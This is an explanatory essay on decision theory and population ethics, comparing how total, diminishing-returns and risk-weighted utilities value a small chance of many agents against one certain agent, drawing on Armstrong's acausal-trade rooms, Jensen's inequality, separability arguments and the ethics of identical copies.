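# Uncertainty about how many agents exist, under total and diminishing-returns utilities

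## What is being compared, and where does the question come from?

Some goals concern how much of something exists, no matter who produces it, such as wanting there to be more happy people or more good music. Someone with such a goal may not know how many others are working towards it in places they can't reach, and then has to put a value on possibilities that differ in that number. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and to population ethics, which compares worlds containing different numbers of people. It also involves anthropics, the study of what an agent can infer from its own existence, because the agent is one of those it is trying to count.

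Suppose somebody wants staples to exist, and every workshop that makes them produces 1,000. In one situation, there is certainly one workshop. In the other, there is a 1-in-100 chance that there are 100 workshops and a 99-in-100 chance that there are none. The expected number of staples is 1,000 in both. The two situations are equally good if every staple counts the same, but the gamble is worse, possibly much worse, if each additional staple counts for less when there are already many.

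### Utility and an unknown number

The usual tool for such comparisons is expected utility. A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* builds a decision out of acts (what the agent can do), states (what lies outside its control) and outcomes (what results from an act in a state), and defines the expected utility of an act A as

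EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P_A(o) is its probability given that the agent does A.

In the staples case, the number of agents working towards the objective is a random variable N, meaning that it has several possible values, each with a probability. The certain workshop has N = 1 with probability 1, while the gamble has N = 100 with probability 0.01 and N = 0 with probability 0.99. More generally, the gamble gives a 1/Ω chance of Ω (omega) agents and otherwise none, where Ω is any large number.

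Choosing under uncertainty requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but now taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 4.4. The same difficulty arises with workshops. Two people can agree that more staples are always better and still disagree about the gamble, because they disagree about how much better each increase is.

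We can choose the unit and zero point of utility freely, because multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no verdict. So we can give a world with no workshops a score of zero, at least for objectives under which such a world has a score.

### Total, diminishing-returns and average objectives

A **total utility** is the sum of the desired things in the world, so each additional one counts as much as the one before. If the output of one workshop counts as 1, a hundred workshops count as 100, and the gamble is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as the certain workshop. The counterpart in population ethics is totalism, the view that one world is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes a world's value as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being.

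Under a **diminishing-returns utility**, each additional desired thing adds less value than the last, so value is a concave function of the total. The square root is one example. One workshop is worth 1, four are worth 2 and a hundred are worth 10. The second workshop adds about 0.41, and the hundredth adds only 0.05. A 1% chance of a hundred workshops is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, a tenth of the value of one certain workshop.

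The idea is old in the theory of money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, while a pauper could not, since each further ducat means less to a person the more he has. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles for a similar thought about worlds, that increases in population have more value at low levels than at high ones. Greaves gives a formula for one family of these views: average well-being multiplied by g(number of people), where g keeps rising but flattens out towards a ceiling. If all the lives are equally good, the average is a constant, and value depends on numbers through g alone, much as it does with identical workshops. (The square root has no ceiling, so it is a milder case.)

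"Diminishing returns" has a different meaning in some related work. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents in disconnected parts of a large universe who can invest resources in their own goals or in each other's. In its examples, the diminishing returns are returns to the resources an agent invests, as when a workshop gets fewer staples out of each further tonne of steel. A person who simply adds up all the staples in the world still has a total utility, even if the workshops have diminishing returns in this sense. Under diminishing-returns utility as defined above, each further staple adds less utility as the world's total grows, even if every workshop gets the same number of staples from each tonne of steel.

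An **average utility** is the mean score of all the items or individuals concerned. If staples are scored by quality, one workshop making staples of quality 6 has a value of 6, and so do a hundred such workshops. If one workshop makes staples of quality 6 and another makes the same number of quality 4, the value is 5. The gamble has no clear value on this measure, because in 99 cases out of 100 there are no staples to average. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, leave empty worlds out of their analysis because average utilitarianism and some other views do not rank them. To compare the gamble with the certain workshop by average utility, we must either assign a score to the empty world or assume that some other staples exist anyway.

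Tarsney and Thomas give an example that shows how far the total and average views can diverge. Ten billion people all have welfare 1, and we can either raise everyone to 2 or create n new people with welfare 1.5. On the total view, creating the new people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion, because 1.5n is then more than the ten billion units gained by raising everyone to 2. On the average view, raising everyone is always better, because it brings the average to 2, while adding new people leaves it below 1.5 however large n is.

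### Armstrong's rooms

The comparison between a 1/Ω chance of Ω agents and one certain agent comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of eight short posts, where he made it almost in passing. In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact benefit each other, each serving the other's goal because it predicts that the other does the same. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Acausal Trade*, the two need not resemble each other, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. An agent can therefore only estimate how likely its partners are to exist, and it weights the favours it does them accordingly.

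Armstrong's model is a set of separate rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability p_i and wants to maximise its own utility u_i. It acts only inside its room, where it may sacrifice some u_i to raise another agent's utility. The agents never meet. They are not sure the others exist, may be wrong about what the others want, and may not know how many rooms there are.

Armstrong makes three simplifying assumptions. The number of rooms is finite, though possibly very large, because it is unclear how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a world. Bargaining is one for one, so a fair deal gives both sides the same benefit on their own utility scales. There are also no pre-existence deals, in which an agent would honour a bargain it might have made before it knew who it would turn out to be. Armstrong compares these deals to insurance against never existing. Once an agent exists,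 it has nothing to gain by signing, because the agents it would compensate do not exist and cannot pay it back. He allows for exceptions, such as a large network of agents who enforce the bargain on everyone. Without such a network, what an agent does for others depends on which other agents are likely to exist, so the distribution of N matters a good deal.

The probabilities p_i alone do not determine that distribution. For example, a hundred rooms might each have a 1-in-100 chance of holding a staple-maker. If the rooms fill independently, N is 0 with probability 0.37, 1 with probability 0.37, and 2 or more with probability 0.26. If a common cause fills either all the rooms or none, N is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The expected number is one in both cases, so both are worth 1 under a total objective. Under the square-root objective, the independent rooms are worth about 0.77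 and the all-or-nothing rooms 0.1. Armstrong's comparison concerns the all-or-nothing case, which has the widest spread possible for a hundred rooms with this average. Uncertainty about a hundred unrelated rooms causes a much smaller loss under the square-root objective.

In a single sentence, Armstrong claims that when U is a total, Ω agents with probability 1/Ω are worth the same as one certain agent, but that when U has diminishing returns, the two can be "very different". He doesn't say how large the difference is or which option is worth more. He was sorting utilities by how easy they are to trade with. Totals are easy, because a partner need only make more of the desired thing. Averages are nearly impossible, because extra copies can do harm, though strictly only copies below the average do. Utilities with diminishing returns fall in between. His example counts unique flourishing humans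 and discounts identical copies, which become likely once the number of humans gets very large. Uncertainty about numbers also affects trade through what he called the double decrease, in which a smaller expected network also makes each member contribute less.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question "What is a small chance of many agents worth?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ even when the objective and the probabilities are fixed. Suppose an agent runs a workshop, and there is a 1-in-100 chance that a hundred others exist elsewhere.

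Armstrong's sentence is about how good a world with N agents is. On the square-root objective, a world with a hundred workshops scores 10, and a 1-in-100 chance of that world scores 0.1. The next three sections cover when such a chance is worth as much as one certain agent, how far it falls short when returns diminish, and the problems that arise when N has no upper limit.

Greaves defines a person's contributive value as the amount by which their existence raises the value of the world, with everyone else's well-being held equal. The corresponding quantity here is how much one further agent adds. On a total objective, the workshop adds 1 whatever happens elsewhere. On the square-root objective, it adds 1 if it is alone and about 0.05 if the hundred others exist, so its expected contribution is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05, or roughly 0.99. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the value of the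 workshop's own work by only about one per cent, even though they reduce the value of the possible crowd by nine-tenths. What an agent adds depends on the background population, meaning those who exist whatever it does, which is covered in the section on how many others are already at work. What agents offer each other in trade depends on the same marginal quantities.

*What follows if all N agents choose alike?* Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people, chosen because they think alike, each either add $2 to the payoff of every other player or take $5 for themselves. Taking the $5 leaves a player better off whatever the others do, but each player ends up with $5 if all twenty take it and $38 if all twenty give. Whether a player should compare these two outcomes when choosing depends on how to read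 P_A(o) in the formula for expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the conditional probability of the outcome given the act, so it includes what the act indicates about similar people. Under causal decision theory, only what the act causes counts.

For the workshop, the change of reading raises the stakes on both objectives, but much more on the total one. Suppose the hundred possible others are sure to work if the agent works and to stay idle if it stays idle. On the total objective, the decision to work is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2, twice what it was worth when the agent considered only its own output. On the square-root objective, it is worth about 1.09, up from 0.99. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that, for an altruist, the existence of correlated decision-makers raises the stakes under evidential decision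 theory (EDT) but not under causal decision theory. Wilkinson goes further in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, arguing that EDT, given plausible empirical assumptions, implies neutrality towards risk in moral decisions. If he is right, an evidentialist may have less room to treat the gamble and the certain workshop differently than the square-root objective implies. The section on agents who choose alike discusses this.

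All three calculations took the 1-in-100 chance as given. In practice an agent has to estimate it, and the agent's own existence may be part of the evidence. The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions are two rival rules for using that evidence. They have their own section, before the one on background populations, and the last section is about how an agent should combine these considerations.

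## When is a small chance of many agents worth exactly one certain agent?

Suppose each agent working towards an objective adds the same amount of value, a, and the objective is a total utility. One certain agent is then worth a. The gamble on Ω agents has two possible outcomes, so its expected utility is

EU = (1/Ω) × (Ω × a) + (1 − 1/Ω) × 0
= (1/Ω) × Ω × a
= a.

Ω agents are worth Ω times as much as one, so a 1/Ω chance of Ω agents is worth exactly one certain agent, whatever the size of Ω. A one-in-a-million chance of a million workshops is worth one workshop, and so is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred.

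The same working covers any other distribution of N. If N agents are worth a × N, then

EU = Σ P(N = n) · a · n = a · Σ n · P(N = n) = a · E[N],

where the sums run over every possible number n, and E[N] is the expected number of agents. Someone with a total utility therefore needs to know only E[N]. The three distributions below have the same expected number but very different variances (the variance is the average squared distance from the expected number).

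| Distribution of N | E[N] | Variance of N | Value under a total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for certain | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | a |
| Half chance of two, otherwise none | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 | a |
| 1% chance of 100, otherwise none | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 99 | a |

In Armstrong's model, an agent with a total objective can therefore add up the rooms' probabilities, p_1 + p_2 + p_3 and so on, without considering how the rooms are correlated.

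### What the equality depends on

For the two to be equal, value has to add up across places. Armstrong gives a counterexample, a utility that counts the named nodes in a network where every node knows the name of every other. A second network in a sealed room doesn't enlarge the first, because its nodes can't learn the first network's names. Suppose the utility is the size of the largest such network, and each agent builds one with 1,000 nodes. A hundred agents then achieve 1,000, the same as one agent, so a 1% chance of a hundred agents is worth only 10. Armstrong uses the example to make a point about trade. A partner can increase this utility by connecting its nodes to the agent's own network, but even a willing partner can't do so from a sealed room.

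When the value of a group of agents isn't the sum of their individual values, a small chance of many agents can also be better than one certain agent. For example, someone might want all hundred songs in a songbook to be sung and see no value in an incomplete set. If each agent sings a different song, it takes a hundred agents to produce any value, so even a 1% chance of a hundred agents is better than one certain agent.

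Each agent's output must also be the same whatever N is. If all the workshops share one stock of steel, enough for 1,000 staples, then a hundred workshops make ten staples each, and a 1% chance of a hundred workshops is worth 10 staples instead of 1,000. Armstrong's model excludes shared stocks, because each agent acts only inside its own room. But output can vary with N for other reasons. If there are many workshops only in worlds where steel is cheap, and each one makes 1,500 staples there, the gamble is worth 0.01 × 100 × 1,500 = 1,500 staples, more than a certain workshop that makes 1,000. Trade can also make output depend on N, since in Armstrong's double decrease each agent contributes less when it expects fewer partners.

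The derivation gave the world without agents a value of zero. That number is only a choice of scale, but the first workshop must add as much value as each later one. Someone who thinks a world with no staples is a special disaster might score it at −50 and score every other world by its number of workshops. One certain workshop is then worth 1, but a 1% chance of 100 workshops, with none otherwise, is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−50) = −48.5.

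So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected value, but it might not. Wilkinson points out in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that expected utility theory allows utility to be any increasing function of moral value. An agent can therefore judge a hundred workshops to be a hundred times as good as one, yet prefer one certain workshop to a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred, because its utility is the square root of that value. An agent might also ignore very small probabilities. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, mentions this as one way to reject fanaticism, the view that for any finite good, even a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger finite good is better. An agent that treats every chance below one in a thousand as zero will still value a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred workshops the same as one certain workshop, but will give no value to a one-in-a-million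 chance of a million. Risk-weighted theories, which the next section covers, are another alternative to maximising expected value.

E[N] must also be finite. If there is a 1/2 chance of 2 agents, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end, each possibility adds 1 to E[N], so E[N] is infinite and no finite number of certain agents can match it. The section on numbers without an upper limit covers such cases.

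Finally, 1/Ω must be the probability assigned by someone outside the situation, who has not taken their own existence into account. Suppose that, to an outsider, there is a 1% chance of a hundred workshops and otherwise there are none. A woman who knows this and finds herself running one of the workshops can conclude that there are a hundred, so the 1% is no longer her probability. Most cases are less clear-cut, and the updated probability then depends on the rules for reasoning from one's own existence, which have their own section.

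### Diminishing returns inside a room

The equality still holds when each agent gets diminishing returns from its own resources, because the agents' outputs are still added together. Suppose a workshop with r tonnes of steel makes 1,000 × √r staples, so that four tonnes yield 2,000 staples and sixteen tonnes yield only 4,000. If every workshop has four tonnes, a 1% chance of a hundred workshops is worth 0.01 × 100 × 2,000 = 2,000 staples, the same as one certain workshop.

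The result changes if the gamble is on the size of one workshop instead of the number of workshops. A single workshop with 400 tonnes makes 20,000 staples, so a 1% chance of having it is worth 200 staples. That is a tenth of the 2,000 staples made by a guaranteed workshop with four tonnes. Even someone who counts every staple equally should therefore ask whether "a hundred times as much" means a hundred times as many agents or one agent with a hundred times the resources.

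World-wide diminishing returns, as in the square-root objective, apply only after the rooms' outputs have been added together, and the equality then fails.

In population ethics, some views value additional people linearly and others give them diminishing returns. Prioritarianism, as Tarsney and Thomas define it, is linear in the number of people. It applies a concave function to each person's welfare, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, and then adds up the results. If the function is the square root, a person with welfare 4 counts as 2 and a hundred such people count as 200. A 1% chance of a hundred people with welfare 4 is therefore worth exactly as much as one such person for certain.

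The equality also holds under critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before summing. A new life therefore improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. If the level is 2 and everyone has welfare 1, each person adds −1, so a 1% chance of a hundred such people is exactly as bad as one for certain.

Variable value views, which Hurka introduced, apply the concave function to the number of people instead, so the equality generally fails. Tarsney and Thomas note that these views can behave like the total view when populations are small, because the curve may be nearly straight there. In that range, the small chance of many people is worth almost as much as one certain person.

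### Should the value of a world be a sum?

The best-known argument for adding up relies on separability. In *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022), Thomas describes this roughly as the principle that, when comparing two outcomes, we can ignore anyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both.

On the average view, adding a person with welfare 5 improves the world if everyone else who ever lives has an average of 4, and makes it worse if they have an average of 6. So, in the standard example, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit in 1984. If we rule out all such dependence between people, and add a few standard assumptions (for example, that it doesn't matter which person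 has which level of welfare), the only views left are those that add up some function of each person's welfare. Total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism and prioritarianism are all views of this kind.

But this result concerns only the ranking of outcomes, and the total and square-root objectives rank worlds in the same order. They can favor different choices only under risk. Suppose someone with the square-root objective must choose between one workshop for certain and an even chance of three or none. If no other workshops exist, the certain workshop is worth 1 and the gamble 0.87. If a hundred workshops already exist in a galaxy she can't reach, the certain one adds 0.050 and the gamble 0.074, so she should now take the gamble. It seems odd that workshops she can't affect would reverse her choice.

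A version of separability for risky options rules out this reversal. It requires that adding the same background prospect to two options never changes which is better. Wilkinson considers two bets on a fair coin, one paying 1 on heads and the other paying 1 on tails, which are equally good. Adding a distant bet that pays 1 on heads to each gives one combination that pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails, and another that pays 1 either way. If the distant bet can't affect the comparison, these combinations are also equally good, so an even chance of 2 is worth exactly 1 for certain.

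The same reasoning extends to a hundred workshops. Suppose a hundred rooms each hold a different ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery, and a room gets a workshop if its ticket wins. Exactly one workshop will exist. If room 2's ticket is replaced with a copy of room 1's, room 2 still has a 1% chance of a workshop. Its prospect taken alone is as good as before, and by separability the other rooms can't change this. Repeating the replacement for rooms 3 to 100 leaves every room with the same ticket. There is then a 1% chance of a hundred workshops and a 99% chance of none, and no step made things better or worse. The argument doesn't assume that anyone maximises expected value.

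A cautious person can object that each step made the whole prospect riskier. Wilkinson recognises the appeal of this objection, because adding a second bet on heads to a first doubles the stake, whereas adding a bet on tails cancels the risk. He defends a weaker principle that applies only when the background is statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt normally are. This principle doesn't support the argument about the hundred rooms, because the rooms all depend on the same lottery.

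Yet the weaker principle rules out nearly all caution about risk when Wilkinson combines it with stochastic dominance, which says that a prospect is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. For any two options with different expected values, we can add a background so uncertain that the option with the higher expected value becomes better by stochastic dominance. Since the background is independent of both options, the weaker principle implies that this option was better without it too. So a 1% chance of 101 workshops is better than one workshop for certain, and a 1% chance of 99 is worse. The principles don't prove that a 1% chance of 100 is exactly as good as one for certain, because they don't yield all of expected value theory's verdicts of indifference. Wilkinson accepts that nobody can defend the weaker principle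 by appealing to the caution it rules out.

Russell's more basic objection is that the unrestricted principle contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. His example uses the endless lottery W from earlier, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each give one life fewer at every step, so each gives a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W is better than both X and Y, so by separability, W here together with W far away must be better than X here together with Y far away.

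Russell then combines these results by adding a coin toss. On heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives one less than twice the result of W; on tails, they swap. X and Y still have the probabilities just described, but together they always produce twice the result of W, which is as many lives as the two copies of W produce. One combination can't be better than the other when both always contain the same number of lives. Russell concludes that our intuitions about separability, though strong, "are not to be trusted".

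The contradiction requires a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes, while the argument about the hundred rooms needs only a hundred tickets. Russell agrees that separability, restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes, is consistent with stochastic dominance. But he doubts that we can justify the restriction, because the idea that distant people are irrelevant supports the unrestricted principle just as well. Wilkinson adds that the restricted principle would still let a choice today depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played an endless lottery. The equality for a hundred workshops is therefore consistent, but its most natural justification also supports a principle that can't be true if only numbers matter.

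We could instead keep separability and deny that numbers are all that matter. In a model Russell describes, nearby events and distant events each have a utility with an upper limit, and the utility of the world is the sum of the two. Returns therefore diminish locally, on the scale of a galaxy. If we extend the model to a hundred galaxies, a hundred agents in separate galaxies are still worth a hundred times as much as one, but a hundred agents in the same galaxy are worth less. The equality then depends on where the agents are and how we divide the world into regions.

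One can also reject the Egyptian example's absurd result without accepting separability between all people. Tarsney and colleagues describe an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people with a morally significant relationship, such as members of one political community. This person can ignore the Egyptians but may still think it wrong to have a child who would be much worse off than the rest of the community. This view gives little support for rejecting additivity in Armstrong's rooms, where the agents have no dealings with each other.

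Some goals do depend on what exists elsewhere, which is a better reason to reject additivity there. Hurka argues that valuing extra people less when the population is already large has more attractive consequences, in a wide range of cases, than either the total or the average principle. One drawback of the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with high welfare, there is a better and larger one in which everyone has much lower, though still positive, welfare. Limiting how much value population size can add avoids this conclusion, at least when there is no one else in the world.

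Personal goals can also have diminishing returns. Someone who wants snow leopards to exist somewhere has good reason to ask whether a distant planet already has them, and may reasonably care much less about a hundredth colony than about the first.

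## How much is the small chance worth when returns diminish?

Someone who cares less about a hundredth colony of snow leopards than about the first will value a 1% chance of a hundred colonies less than one guaranteed colony. The size of the difference depends on the shape of the utility function, and for some shapes it is tiny.

It is easy to show that the gamble can't be worth more. Let a world with no agents be worth 0, let d₁ be the value that the first agent adds, d₂ the value that the second adds, and so on. Then

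u(Ω) = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_Ω.

When returns diminish, no later agent adds more than the first, which adds d₁ = u(1). So u(Ω) is at most Ω × u(1), and a 1/Ω chance of Ω agents is worth at most u(1). It is worth less than u(1) if any later agent adds less than the first.

This is a special case of Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If u is concave, then for any distribution of N,

E[u(N)] ≤ u(E[N]).

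In words, the average of the values is never greater than the value of the average. To prove it for two outcomes, suppose that N is y with probability p and otherwise x, where x is the smaller number. The mean is m = x + p(y − x). A concave curve never gets steeper as we move to the right, so its average slope from x to m is at least its average slope from m to y:

[u(m) − u(x)] / (m − x) ≥ [u(y) − u(m)] / (y − m).

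Since m − x = p(y − x) and y − m = (1 − p)(y − x), we can multiply both sides by p(1 − p)(y − x) to get

(1 − p)[u(m) − u(x)] ≥ p[u(y) − u(m)],

which rearranges to

u(m) ≥ (1 − p)u(x) + p·u(y).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the gamble. Armstrong's comparison has x = 0, y = Ω and p = 1/Ω, so m = 1. For a gamble with more than two outcomes, we can replace any two with their weighted average, which never lowers the expected utility, and repeat until only the mean is left.

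### The equivalence ratio

To measure the gap, we can divide the value of the gamble by the value of one certain agent. With u(0) = 0, this **equivalence ratio** is

u(Ω) / (Ω u(1)).

Under a total utility, a 1/Ω chance of Ω agents is worth the same as one certain agent. With diminishing returns, it is worth between 1/Ω and 1 times as much, as long as extra agents never make things worse. The **break-even probability**, the chance of Ω agents that would be exactly as good as one certain agent, is u(1) / u(Ω).

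| Value of N agents | Ratio at Ω = 100 | Break-even probability at Ω = 100 | Ratio at Ω = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (linear) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| √N | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| log(1 + N) | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.00002 |
| 1 − exp(−N) | 0.016 | 0.63 | 0.0000016 |
| 1 − exp(−N/1000) | 0.95 | 0.0105 | 0.001 |
| 1 if at least one agent exists, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The linear row uses the total utility from the last section. On the square-root objective, a hundred agents are worth ten times as much as one, so the gamble breaks even when the chance of getting them is one in ten. The logarithmic objective flattens faster, from about 0.69 for one agent to 4.6 for a hundred, so a hundred agents are worth less than seven times as much as one.

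The fourth objective has a maximum of 1, and a single agent achieves 63% of it. Five agents achieve 99%, so increasing the number from five to a hundred adds almost nothing. The last objective is the extreme case, where one agent achieves the full value. A chance of a hundred agents is then as good as one guaranteed agent only if the hundred are also guaranteed.

The fifth row has the same formula as the fourth, stretched out a thousandfold, and yet its ratio is 0.95. A hundred agents achieve only 9.5% of the maximum, and that part of the curve is almost straight. The bend comes at around a thousand agents. With Ω at a million, the gamble is far beyond the bend and the ratio drops to 0.001, about the same as for the square root. What matters is therefore where the curve bends relative to Ω. A ceiling isn't decisive either way, since the logarithm has no ceiling and still gives a much lower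 ratio at Ω = 100 than the fifth objective does. (A ceiling does limit how far the break-even probability can fall as Ω grows, which makes bounded utilities a possible answer to the extreme gambles in the next section.)

All of these figures assume that no other agents exist. They also show that the value of the small chance depends greatly on how returns diminish. Armstrong's phrase "very different" fits the last row, but a person with the fifth objective could treat a 1% chance of a hundred agents much like one certain agent and lose only about 5%.

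### Counting distinct lives

Armstrong's own example, a utility that counts unique flourishing humans, gives us a curve that we can derive from the objective. Suppose there are K equally likely kinds of life, each agent creates one life at random, and value is the number of different kinds that exist. A given life has a 1 − 1/K chance of not being of some particular kind. All N lives miss that kind with probability (1 − 1/K)^N, so the kind exists with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N. Adding this up over all K kinds gives the expected number of distinct kinds:

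K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N).

With a hundred kinds and a hundred agents, the expected number of distinct kinds is 100 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 63.4. One agent always produces one kind, so the equivalence ratio is about 0.63. Each new kind counts as much as the last, so returns diminish only because each additional agent is more likely to duplicate an existing kind.

K, the number of kinds, determines where this curve bends. If there are a thousand kinds, a hundred agents produce about 95 of them, and the ratio is 0.95, as in the fifth row of the table. If there is only one kind, the ratio is 0.01, as in the last row. The ratio also depends on how many lives each agent creates. Suppose there are a hundred kinds and each agent creates a hundred lives. Then one agent produces about 63 kinds, a hundred agents produce all hundred, and the ratio falls to 0.016.

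Unequal chances make duplicates more common. If half of all lives are of a single kind and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 99, a hundred agents who create one life each produce about 40 kinds instead of 63. If the agents all reason alike and choose the same kind, they produce only one. Agents in sealed rooms can't divide the kinds among themselves, but each could choose at random, which would again produce about 63.

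If two lives are the same kind only when they are identical in every detail, K is enormous and duplicates are rare until the number of people is enormous too, as Armstrong says, so the ratio for a hundred agents is very close to 1. If near-duplicates also count as the same kind, K is smaller and the ratio can be much lower. So we need to know how similar two lives have to be before the second one counts for less, and whether even an exact copy should count for less.

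### Do identical copies count in full?

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, by Wei Dai, describes a thought experiment that matches Armstrong's comparison almost exactly, with Ω = 100. All of humanity lives in a computer simulation, and a hundred identical copies of it are running in different places. The organisation running them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one until the end of the universe, or it can make a fair bet at 99 to 1, which pays for all hundred copies if it wins and leaves none if it loses. A utilitarian who adds up the value of every copy is indifferent. Dai would keep the one copy, and guesses that most people would too, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much as long as one survives. He says he doesn't know how to fit this intuition into an ethical theory.

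One possible explanation is that the extra copies add no experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Unification. It holds that two brains in exactly the same state share one stream of experience. On this view, "at least one exists" would be the right objective for identical copies, even for someone who adds up all the experience in the world. Bostrom argues instead for Duplication, the view that the two brains have two experiences.

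His ethical argument is that, under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, so we would have no hedonistic reason to avoid it. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which he thought quite likely given cosmological data. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and nothing we did could affect which experiences exist.

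Bostrom's other argument is about evidence. In a universe that big, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin even if it is really 2.7, because their instruments fail. We can still trust our own reading of 2.7, since far more observers get the correct reading than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, correct readings no longer outnumber wrong ones in this way.

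Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps them piece by piece until all their matter has changed places. He argues that if you started as one of the brains, you never moved, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we decide is "you".

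Bostrom's arguments make it hard to defend Dai's choice by denying that the other copies have experiences. But they don't show that a second identical experience adds as much value as the first.

William MacAskill proposes a theory of this kind in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), a draft based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. He compares a world of very many excellent and very different lives with an equally large world in which everyone is a copy of the best-off person in the first. The second world has higher total and average wellbeing, but he finds it worse. He points out that replicas of Michelangelo's *David* seem worth less the more of them there are, and that most of us would not choose to relive one perfect experience forever, even if we could never get bored.

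His theory arranges the possible types of experience in a space, with similar types close together. Each experience adds welfare to its own spot and those nearby, with diminishing returns at every spot. In a toy version, the space is a grid of nine cells, and x units of welfare in a cell are worth x/(x + 1). One life with welfare 6, placed in the middle of an edge, adds one unit to each of six cells and is worth 6 × ½ = 3. A hundred identical lives add a hundred units to each of the same six cells and are worth about 5.94. The equivalence ratio is about 0.02, so this toy theory strongly supports keeping the one copy.

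The full theory may not support this. By default, it has what MacAskill calls soft saturation, meaning that value stays almost proportional to welfare until there are many very similar experiences. If a hundred copies are too few for returns to diminish noticeably, the ratio is close to 1 and Dai's two options are almost equally good.

Suffering is a harder problem for the theory. By default, the theory treats good and bad experiences symmetrically, so a hundredth copy of a torment adds less badness than the first. A 1% chance of a hundred identical people in torment is then less bad than the certainty of one. Bostrom's example of copying a brain in pain also seems to count against this, though less strongly than against Unification, because on this theory the copy still makes things somewhat worse. MacAskill concedes that his theory's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept,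 but thinks any theory that avoids fanaticism will have similar ones.

We might instead value variety only for its effects, such as exploration and learning. MacAskill doesn't think this explains the whole intuition. A critical response, *The reified referent*, accepts that variety could have instrumental value but warns that valuing it may widen the gap between the best and worst experiences. On the instrumental view, Dai's copies should count in full, because they can't learn anything from each other whether or not they are identical.

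### Diminishing returns or dislike of risk?

In the comments on Dai's post, one reader gave a simpler explanation, which was that he would rather have X for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred times X, whatever X is. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because the first $100 is worth more to them than the last, and that we therefore still have to explain why the first copy of a simulation would be worth more than the last.

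The reply reflects the orthodox view in economics and decision theory. According to *What is risk aversion*, this view identifies aversion to risk about a good with a concave utility function for that good. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that this confuses two attitudes. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100, but Alice's reason concerns how much the outcomes are worth, while Bob's concerns the gamble as a whole.

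In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. For a gamble that gives y with probability p and otherwise x, where x is no better than y, the value is

u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility, but if r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × $100 = $25, even to someone who values every dollar equally.

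The same weighting reduces the value of Armstrong's gamble. With linear value and r(p) = p², a 1/Ω chance of Ω agents is worth

(1/Ω)² × Ω = 1/Ω.

At Ω = 100, the gamble is worth 0.01, the same as under "at least one exists", even though the hundredth agent adds as much value as the first. If the agent also has the square-root objective, the gamble is worth 0.01² × 10 = 0.001. A low value for the gamble therefore doesn't prove that returns diminish.

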